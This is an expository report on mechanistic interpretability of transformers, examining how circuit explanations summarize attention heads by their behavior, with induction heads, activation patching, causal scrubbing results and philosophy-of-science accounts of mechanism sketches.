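# Behavioral Summaries of Unopened Parts in Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

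## Circuit explanations and the parts they leave unopened

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior by finding the internal parts responsible and working out how they produce it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The usual product is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that together produce one behavior, with an account of what each part contributes.

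Circuit explanations often treat some parts less thoroughly than the rest. Researchers run the network on a set of inputs and record what a part does, for example that it attends to the previous word or responds to names. This behavioral summary relates the part's inputs to its outputs but doesn't explain how its weights (the numbers fixed in training) produce that relation. A part that an explanation covers only in this way is an unopened part, or black box. Philosophers of science draw a more general version of this distinction. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies component parts, their causal interactions and their organization, and they contrast it with models that merely re-describe the phenomenon. An explanation of a circuit with an unopened part is mechanistic about the network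 as a whole but only re-describes what happens inside that part.

### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In Millière and Buckner's example, "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". For each token, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding and passes it through a stack of layers. A final matrix then converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

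The residual stream runs between the two ends. At each position, it is the running total of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Every layer reads from this total through a matrix multiplication and adds its output back in, so a part in layer 2 can affect a part in layer 9 by adding a vector to the total.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success with them than with attention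 layers, so they studied small models without MLP layers.

A head does two separable jobs. Its QK part (for query and key) settles where the head looks. For a given position i, it computes a score for every position j up to i, and a function known as softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A head "attends to" a position when the weight there is large, and the full set of weights is the head's attention pattern. The OV part (for output and value) settles what the head copies from the places it attends to. If x(i) stands for the residual stream at position i, then, leaving out a scaling constant,

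A(i, j) = softmax over j of [ x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j) ]

output at i = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_OV x(j)

where W_QK and W_OV are two fixed matrices of weights. Nothing in W_OV affects where the head looks, and nothing in W_QK affects what it copies once it looks there.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-studied circuit in the language model GPT-2 small for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and the circuit includes 26 of these heads, grouped into seven classes. Roughly, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) steer later heads away from that name, and name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The helper heads include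 two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 2.2, where the first number gives the layer and the second the head.

The evidence that a head belongs in such a circuit comes mostly from ablation, which means replacing the head's output and observing the effect. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on a head's average output, so they used its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. A third option is the head's output on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for this option, which is that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input would produce.

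Replacing an activation with its value from another input is also called activation patching, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats it as the main causal technique in the field. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two prompts that differ in one fact, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP layer. The experimenter then runs the network on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites that layer's output with the saved one, and compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

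Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one shows whether a part is necessary for the behavior, while patching the other way shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The necessity test finds both the head and the neuron, but the sufficiency test finds only the neuron because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted.

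Neither test shows how the head finds "Nobel". It might look one position back or search for the word "Nobel" wherever it appears, and the patching results on these prompts would be the same. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) includes this limit in its definition of localization, which identifies the parts that matter to a behavior but "does not consider what computations they perform".

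Researchers test a whole circuit the same way, by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original behavior survives, which is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues measured this behavior as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit averaged 0.46 less, or 87% of the model's performance. That number depends on details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ablated connections instead of whole heads and got substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. Scores fell when they substituted outputs from other inputs instead of averages. They also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

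Faithfulness tests also do not check the descriptions attached to a circuit's heads ("previous-token head", "name mover"), and this is the gap that matters most for unopened parts. During the test, the heads inside the circuit run on their own trained weights and the descriptions are not used in the calculation, so a circuit could score 87% even if every head were mislabeled.

### What a behavioral summary has to state

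The labels therefore need their own test, but first they must be stated precisely enough to be true or false. That requires specifying five items. For the claim "this head attends to the previous token", they might read as follows.

| Item | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Component | Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, QK part only |
| Inputs and outputs | In: the residual stream at positions 1 to i, as it enters the head's layer. Out: the attention weights A(i, 1) to A(i, i) |
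| Claimed relation | A(i, i − 1) = 1 and every other weight is 0, for each i from 2 on |
| Domain | English web text, first 300 tokens of each document |
| Tolerance | A(i, i − 1) is at least 0.9 at 99% of positions |

The domain and tolerance here are illustrative, not measured. The example covers only the QK part because the name "previous-token head" usually also implies that the head copies information about the previous token forward. That second claim is about the OV part and needs five entries of its own.

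Published summaries tend to give the first three items and are vague about the rest. Elhage and colleagues write that a head in their two-layer model "primarily attends to the previous token", and to a lesser extent to the present token and the one two back. The reader has to guess from the attention patterns shown how much "primarily" is, and on what text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged by eye that a head in their own small model attends "almost 100%" to the previous token. Wang and colleagues went further by running GPT-2 small on random sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once, and averaging every head's attention to the position just before. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the highest averages. This checks the behavior on a stated domain, but a ranking only shows which heads behave most like previous-token heads, not how close they come.

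*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on the same task, still repeats the roles of the name-mover and S-inhibition heads without giving either item. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) does name a domain. It scores heads for pattern copying by their average attention on randomly generated repeated sequences.

A true summary of a head's behavior can become false if it leaves out which inputs it applies to. Wang and colleagues class head 0.10 in their circuit as a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it attends from the second "John" to the first. On repeated random tokens, the head fails the test for that role. On ordinary web text, it attends mostly to the current token, but attends to an earlier copy when the token is a repeated name.

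The tolerance matters because an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A head that always puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token has the same average as one that puts all of it there at nine positions in ten and none at the tenth. The difference is important to someone who worries about rare failures. For whole circuits, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise measure the average effect that a hypothesis leaves unexplained, but suggest using the maximum when rare failures matter. Sometimes even the average is modest. The four S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John", so "attends to the second John" leaves out about half of their attention.

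*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue a repeated pattern, and defined them by observed behavior because weight analysis becomes much harder in large models. In a replication note published with the paper, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how well simple rules could replace heads' actual attention patterns in two-layer models. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with the idealized version, which puts all weight on the position before, recovered 99% of the difference in loss (the network's prediction error) caused by ablating the head. A similarly simple rule for the pattern-continuing head in the next layer recovered only about 65%. In those models, the label "previous-token head" was therefore an almost complete description of the head's attention, at least on average, while the other label was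 only a rough one.

### Three claims that resemble a summary

A mechanistic description of a previous-token head would explain how the weights single out position i − 1. Elhage and colleagues indicate how this could work when a network encodes position in sine waves. Suppose two coordinates of the vector at position i hold cos(ωi) and sin(ωi). Stepping back one position is the same as rotating that pair by a fixed angle ω. If W_QK performs the rotation, the score between i and j becomes cos(ω(i − 1 − j)), which peaks at j = i − 1. With a single frequency, the peak recurs every 2π/ω positions, but several frequencies together can leave one position with a clearly higher score, and softmax can then give it most of the weight. The bare summary that the head attends to the previous token predicts the same attention, but the mechanistic account also helps us predict where the behavior should break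 down, for instance when the content of some token adds a large score of its own.

Claiming that a part of a network does not matter means that replacing it with its average changes the network's output little. A behavioral summary, by contrast, usually describes what a part that does matter does. Claims that a part does not matter are also less secure than they look. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first also did little harm, but knocking out all of them together reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

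A simplification derived from the weights can be worded just like a behavioral summary but rest on different evidence. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer into six terms, according to whether token content, position or a mixture of the two contributes. They used the position-only terms to show, without running the model on any text, why the layer favors nearby tokens. One of their simplifications is to drop the key bias, a constant vector that GPT-2 adds when it computes keys. The bias shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, and softmax ignores such a shift, so the attention weights stay exactly the same for every input.

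Analyzing a part's weights does not always fully establish what the part does. Elhage and colleagues detect copying heads by the eigenvalues of the OV part, a statistic that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists. They concede that positive eigenvalues establish copying only "on average", so a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it supposedly copies.

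### Where unopened parts sit

Circuit explanations most often leave attention patterns unopened. Researchers work out what a head copies, but observe where it attends without explaining why. Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of their S-inhibition heads among the things they do not understand. They also left the MLP layers running while they analyzed the heads, so their explanation barely even summarizes those layers. The third unopened part is the computation behind a labeled feature, which is a direction in a layer's activity that researchers name after the inputs that activate it. The label describes when the feature is active, but not how the network computes it.

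An explanation might account for nine parts of a circuit using their weights, but for the tenth using only its observed behavior. What can we then conclude about the network, for which inputs, and with what margin of error?

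## Induction heads: one name for a behavior and a mechanism

"Induction head" is the best-known case of one name for both a behavioral summary and a mechanism. After A B ... A, an induction head attends to B and makes B a more likely next token, which helps the model continue a repeated pattern. Researchers worked out from the weights of a small network how two heads together produce this behavior, but in large models they have mostly only observed it. The shared name makes it easy to assume that they have found the mechanism in large models too.

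### How two heads continue a pattern

The usual example comes from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". If the text has mentioned Mr. Dursley and now reads "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". Elhage and colleagues found that a two-layer model without MLP layers does this in three steps.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "ley" attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a vector that encodes "urs" to the residual stream. The position now holds information about its own token and about the token before it.
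2. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "urs" compares its own token with the previous-token information at every earlier position. The position of "ley" matches, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head's OV part copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

Write t(i) for the embedding of the token at position i, and P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the position before, the residual stream at position j now contains t(j) + P t(j − 1). The induction head's score between positions i and j then includes the term

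t(i)ᵀ W_QK P t(j − 1)

Suppose the product W_QK P acts as a matching matrix, so that this number is large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise. The score then peaks at positions j where the preceding token is the same as the current token. The term does not include the token at j, so the head can attend to "ley" without any information about that token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head changes the keys, the vectors that the later head compares with its query.

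The researchers checked the account against the weights. In all the induction heads of their model, both the matching matrix and the copying matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues, as the mechanism requires. The heads also continued sequences of random tokens. The two-head account was still a simplification. After fixing a software bug, they reported that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

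### The definition by behavior

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* extended the study to 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It examined in-context learning, in which a model predicts later tokens better because it can use the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior in a test where the model is given a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head is an induction head if it attends from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). For a sequence of n tokens, the prefix-matching score is roughly the average of the attention weights A(n + i, i + 1).

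Random tokens make this a clean test because grammar and common phrases don't help with prediction, which leaves repetition as almost the only usable pattern. But models are rarely used on this domain. The scores are also continuous, and the definition sets no tolerance for how far a head can fall short and still count as an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) both deal with this by taking the top 2% of heads in each model, so every model has induction heads by construction.

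Researchers disagree on whether the definition of an induction head needs both prefix matching and copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses prefix matching alone, on the grounds that nearly all heads contribute something to copying, so the copying score separates induction heads from others less cleanly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to keep copying in the definition. In its search for the training examples that promote induction heads, a measure based only on attention did worse than one that included the OV part.

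A head can also pass the test by what Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic, which they saw evidence of in GPT-2. Suppose the first "urs" is at position 12. An earlier head at the second "urs" attends back to the first and copies its position, 12, into the current residual stream. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 13, where "ley" is. Because this mechanism uses no previous-token head, removing those heads should disable the K-composition version and leave this one working, although both get the same score on repeated random tokens. The behavioral definition is easy to check, but it supports few predictions about what happens when the network or the kind of text changes.

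### From the score to the circuit

Variengien (2023) argued in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, based on six months of interpretability research at Redwood Research, that many people mix up the two definitions. A typical text introduces induction heads as a two-head circuit, then adds that they may account for most in-context learning in large models. The circuit was found by analyzing the weights of a small model, while the claim about large models concerns heads that scored well on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this gap explicitly and rated their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. They also argued that the smooth trends from small to large models made a shared mechanism the simplest explanation. Readers who forget that this conclusion was tentative end up believing that the mechanism in large models is known.

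Recent texts vary in how carefully they distinguish the behavior from the mechanism. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads, cites the behavioral study for it, and then discusses their role in in-context learning without separating the definitions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also explains the two-head circuit but concedes, citing Variengien, that the evidence from large models is "primarily behavioral". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) limits the circuit to the two-layer model and notes that the mechanism gets more complex in larger models.

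Variengien's main evidence is that heads with high scores do quite different things on natural text. Olsson and colleagues described one such head in their 13-billion-parameter model. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the word in the earlier language that corresponds to the next word of the translation, even when the word order differs. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, higher than the 0.75 of a head that seems to copy text literally. Its copying score is only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the other head, perhaps because later layers process its output further. A third head scores 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying. On lists of labeled phrases such as "June grape: 1", it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier phrases of the same category.

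Name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, are in the top 10% of heads on both scores. So are heads 5.5 and 6.9, which Wang and colleagues do call induction heads. In the sentence about Mary and John, the last token, "to", occurred earlier in "went to the store", so literal induction would predict "the", but the name movers attend to "Mary" instead. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also differ from textbook induction heads, because in this circuit their output matters through its effect on later heads and not by directly raising the logit of the token they attend to.

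Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated processing on natural text and fall back on induction when the input is random tokens, which contain no other patterns to use. The test may also miss some heads. In a comment under the post, Variengien described an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured the increase in the model's loss. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but had low induction scores. Nobody had worked out whether those heads perform some kind of induction on natural text or do something else.

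Most high-scoring heads may still mainly do induction. A head that translates may well use the same mechanism as a head that copies, but match on meaning instead of exact tokens. Finding out requires testing the mechanism itself.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced such a test, based on the idea that an explanation implies which activations one can swap without changing the network's behavior. Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. One might hypothesize that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. If so, replacing A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should not change the output, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Replacing C's activation with its value on any other input should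 not change the output either.

Causal scrubbing makes swaps of both kinds throughout the network in a single run. It works backward from the output, and at each part it draws a random replacement input from those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis includes everything that matters, the average loss should stay the same. If it wrongly leaves something out, the swaps scramble that information, and the loss usually rises. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so faces a harder test. (The method is a close relative of causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one.)

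Redwood applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They used ordinary web text but measured the loss only after tokens where repetition tends to help prediction, whether or not it helped in each case.

The model's loss on this data was 0.160. When the researchers fed the two induction heads an unrelated text and left the rest of the model alone, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the heads' information about the actual text is worth. If a hypothesis leads to a loss of L after scrubbing, its score is

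percent of loss recovered = 100 × (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

According to the textbook mechanism, an induction head's values (the vectors it copies from) should depend only on the embedding of the attended token, its keys only on what the previous-token head brings from one position back, and its queries only on the embedding of the current token. Scrubbing these claims separately recovered 90%, 79% and 51%, respectively. Scrubbing them together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers described the experiment to some of the people behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to predict the result. Their guesses were in the right range, so they had apparently never believed that the textbook version was complete.

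The hypothesis did worst on the queries, although they look like the simplest part of the mechanism. The researchers improved the hypothesis in several steps, mostly by letting more information from the first layer through.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
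| Let queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Run four first-layer heads unaltered for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Summarize three of those heads for queries, and return the keys to the three-position version | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Add a rule for the previous-token head's exceptions to the keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Using three positions helps because the heads seem to match on more than one token. In the Dursley example, both " D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone.

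### A summary that cost almost nothing

The hypothesis that recovers 91% is in one respect less informative than the one that recovers 76%. It reaches that score by letting four first-layer heads run on their own weights and attention patterns, so it specifies only that those heads matter. One is the previous-token head. The other three (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, head 0.2 attends to every occurrence of that word so far.

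The researchers then replaced the attention of these three heads with a behavioral summary, "attends to the current token". They split each head's output into two parts: what it would be if the head attended only to its own position, and the remainder. They computed the first part from the real text and took the remainder from an unrelated text. Recovery on the query path was 97%, compared with 98% when the heads ran unaltered.

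As a description of where the heads attend, the summary is plainly false, since they spread their attention over many positions. It works because of what they output. In the first layer, each position holds only its token's embedding, and this model adds information about position to queries and keys but not to values. Every copy of "Democratic" therefore supplies the same vector. Attention weights add up to one, so if all the attention at position i goes to copies of the token there,

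sum over j of A(i, j) · W_OV t(j) = W_OV t(i)

which is exactly the output the head would have if it attended only to itself. An average attention pattern, which the earlier hypotheses used, handles this case badly. The copies are in different places in every text, so the average may show only 0.3 of the attention on matching positions even when a head never attends anywhere else.

This result is close to the best case for summarizing a part without opening it. The researchers did not explain how the weights of the three heads single out copies of a token, but this hardly mattered for the induction heads' queries. However, head 0.2 also attends to "Democratic" and "Party" at "GOP", and the researchers suspected that the head has other functions, such as directly predicting which words follow others. The summary held for what one pair of later heads reads from these three heads, on text selected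 for repetition, but another part of the network might depend on behavior that the summary leaves out.

Joint recovery fell from 91% to 86% in this step, but this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the summary, because the researchers also changed the keys. The 91% hypothesis used the unaltered four heads for the keys as well. The 86% hypothesis used the earlier, cruder three-position version for the keys, and recovery on the key path dropped from 97% to 91%. A fairer comparison is with the 76% hypothesis, which treats keys and values the same way as the 86% hypothesis and differs only in the queries. The new queries raised joint recovery by ten points over that baseline.

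The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the summary lowered recovery. In every row, the joint figure is within two points of the product of the three separate figures. If that pattern also held for a hypothesis with summarized queries and unaltered keys, joint recovery would be about 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91%. The same product with unsummarized queries is 92%. So the summary probably lowered recovery by about one point, though Redwood reported no experiment that isolates its effect.

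Most of the remaining loss in the keys arises because the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In this model, a curly apostrophe is two tokens, and at "ve" in "I've" the head skips both and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The researchers wrote a crude rule that sorts positions into typical and atypical, and swapped attention only between positions of the same type. This raised recovery on the keys from 91% to 94%. The head's departures from the summary are therefore regular enough for a simple rule to identify some of them, and they affect what a later head does.

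### What "percent of loss recovered" measures

The 35% score depends heavily on which loss is set as 0%. Here, that is the loss when only the induction heads receive the wrong text. If a loss of 1.0 were set as 0% instead, the same textbook mechanism would score 96%. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%, so 35% is not the share of the computation that the mechanism explains or the share of inputs it is right about. For a different network, which checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research set 0% at the loss with randomly shuffled labels, so the two networks' percentages are not comparable.

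Interpreting the score also requires knowing how specific the hypothesis is. A hypothesis that every part and every input matters permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% but explains nothing. The score is an average, like the faithfulness scores of whole circuits, so it is weak evidence about rare inputs.

Even a wrong hypothesis can score high. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish which of them the network uses. In a text where "urs" only follows " D", a head that matches on "urs" alone would look the same as one that matches on both tokens. A hypothesis may also score too high because it omits parts that suppress a behavior. For example, if one part of a network promotes repetition and another suppresses it where it would be a mistake, leaving out the second part can exaggerate how much the first contributes on text where repetition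 is usually right.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". Shlegeris would have found a score of 95% intuitively convincing, but could not say whether lower scores meant that an explanation was mostly right but missing details, or too incomplete to be useful. Results like these contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on interpretability. By contrast, one researcher reported that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up well under a similar test.

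For induction heads, comparing the table's six rows is more informative than any single figure because they all use the same model, data and baseline. The rise from 35% to 76% is therefore good evidence that the heads use information the textbook mechanism leaves out. The model tested is a two-layer model with no MLP layers, the setting where the textbook mechanism is most likely to be complete.

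### What high-scoring heads do in larger models

Since 2025, several studies have looked at what induction heads contribute in models with up to eight billion parameters. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that four such models have two sets of copying heads: token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy whole words and attend to a word's last token, where its meaning tends to be stored.

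The researchers found the two sets by running a model on a prompt that repeats earlier material, patching each head's output into a run where the earlier material was different, and measuring which tokens became more likely. A token head raises the probability of the next token in a random sequence. A concept head raises the probability of the second token of a word like "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing") before the model has produced the first. In Llama-2-7b, the token-copying score correlated at only 0.63 with the usual prefix-matching score, so two behavioral tests for the same kind of head give partly different results.

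When Feucht and colleagues ablated token heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it still copied lists of English words. With 32 of these heads ablated, it began to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", it wrote "my comments on his lines". After the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Ablating concept heads damaged translation but left literal copying intact. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. Repeating a meaningful text therefore does not depend on the heads that do best on random tokens, and a test on random tokens largely misses the concept heads.

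The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning has also become weaker, or at least narrower. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Many heads score fairly high as both types, so they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

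Part of the disagreement with the 2022 study is about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on a new question after ten worked examples. On the older measure, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in their larger models. The kind of task also matters. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) separates tasks whose answer is already in the prompt from tasks that copying cannot solve, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the model has to supply "Cairo" itself. For learning an artificial token sequence, induction heads again look indispensable. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters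 to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above it.

Ablation is also difficult here because one head can take over another's function. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that altering the training data that induction heads learn from moved the scores of all heads in a 14-million-parameter model in broadly the same direction, but strengthened some heads and weakened others in a 160-million-parameter model. The label may not be permanent either. Yin and Steinhardt found that some heads with high induction scores early in training later became function-vector heads, but found none that changed in the opposite direction.

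Two studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, come closer to the mechanism. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Roughly as in the two-head mechanism, earlier heads move information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to that position and copy the name. The details differ. The earlier heads behave like previous-token heads in this prompt, but the strongest contribution to their attention came from a first name matching a title before a name, in an analysis that left out the effect of position. The later heads respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt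 or uncle" feature from the keys of a set of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensated.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that performs induction on rhymes. In a poem where a line ends in "dream", the head attends from a later "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and promotes another line break. Its QK part matches the vowel sound at the end of the line, while its OV part copies the line break as a literal induction head would. Other heads in the model match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The standard induction score misses this behavior because it counts only matches between identical tokens. The summary "copies what it attends to" fits the rhyming head well,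 but "attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one" is wrong in the cases where the head is most active.

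## When an explanation may leave a part unopened

A summary can fit most of what an attention head does and still fail where a researcher wants to use it, so leaving a head unopened needs some justification. Since about 2000, philosophers of science have argued about how much detail a good explanation contains, mostly using nerve cells and proteins as examples. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what we want to explain. The summary "this head attends to the previous token" may be enough to explain how a network handles ordinary text, but far too little to explain what the network does on every possible input.

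### Sketches, schemata and filler terms

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities (such as the channels in a cell membrane) and activities (such as opening or binding) that together produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between the stages. A mechanism schema leaves out detail that scientists already know how to supply. "DNA to RNA to protein" is a schema, because biologists can spell out the chemistry of each step. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. A schema and a sketch can look identical, since both may consist of labeled boxes and arrows.

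Leaving a black box empty is arguably better than filling it with a plausible but false mechanism, because an empty box shows where work remains. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of where a cell gets the energy to build proteins and where it builds them, but the diagram had no step that puts the amino acids in order. The next year James Watson filled this gap by proposing that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it. His proposal was intelligible and agreed with the evidence at the time, but it was wrong.

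Every description also stops at some level of detail. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and say that the stopping point depends on the field. Molecular neurobiologists, for example, stop at molecules and ions and rarely go down to quantum mechanics. People who study transformer circuits usually stop at the weights and operations such as softmax, without continuing down to the transistors.

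In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver places sketches on a continuum that ends in an ideally complete description, which would be too unwieldy to use. On this view, black boxes and question marks are harmless as long as everyone treats them as placeholders. The danger comes from filler terms such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit", which name an activity without specifying what it is. "Coding" is harmless in genetics because biologists can replace it with known chemistry. Elsewhere it may stand for a process nobody understands, and people who forget this have only an illusion of understanding.

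By this standard, "attends to the previous token" is a fairly good description. "Attends" has an exact definition, so the phrase states a checkable relation without claiming what causes it. "Previous-token head" is riskier because it seems to name a type of mechanism, and "induction head" has already misled readers in this way. "S-inhibition head" is riskier still. Wang and colleagues admitted that they did not understand these heads' attention patterns, so the label is a harmless placeholder in their paper, but later writers can repeat it without the admission.

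Craver also distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behavior, from how-actually models, which describe the mechanism that does. The rotation of sine waves that Elhage and colleagues describe is a how-possibly model of a previous-token head. GPT-2 learns its position vectors in training, so determining whether its head 4.11 does anything similar requires examining the model's weights, not just the head's attention patterns.

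### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

The case that philosophers discuss most is a model of the nerve impulse, or action potential. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through, and the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current I across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fiber:

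I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current. Each of these three is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross the membrane, multiplied by the voltage that drives them. The variables n, m and h describe how the potassium and sodium conductances change during the impulse.

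In this report's terms, Hodgkin and Huxley's equation is a circuit explanation with an unopened part. The terms for the membrane's charging and the driving voltages come from known physics. The equations for n, m and h are a behavioral summary of how the membrane's permeability responds to voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley obtained them by fitting curves to measurements, and used two variables for sodium because two were easier to fit than one. From the full set of equations, they could derive the impulse's shape, threshold and speed, and the period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite.

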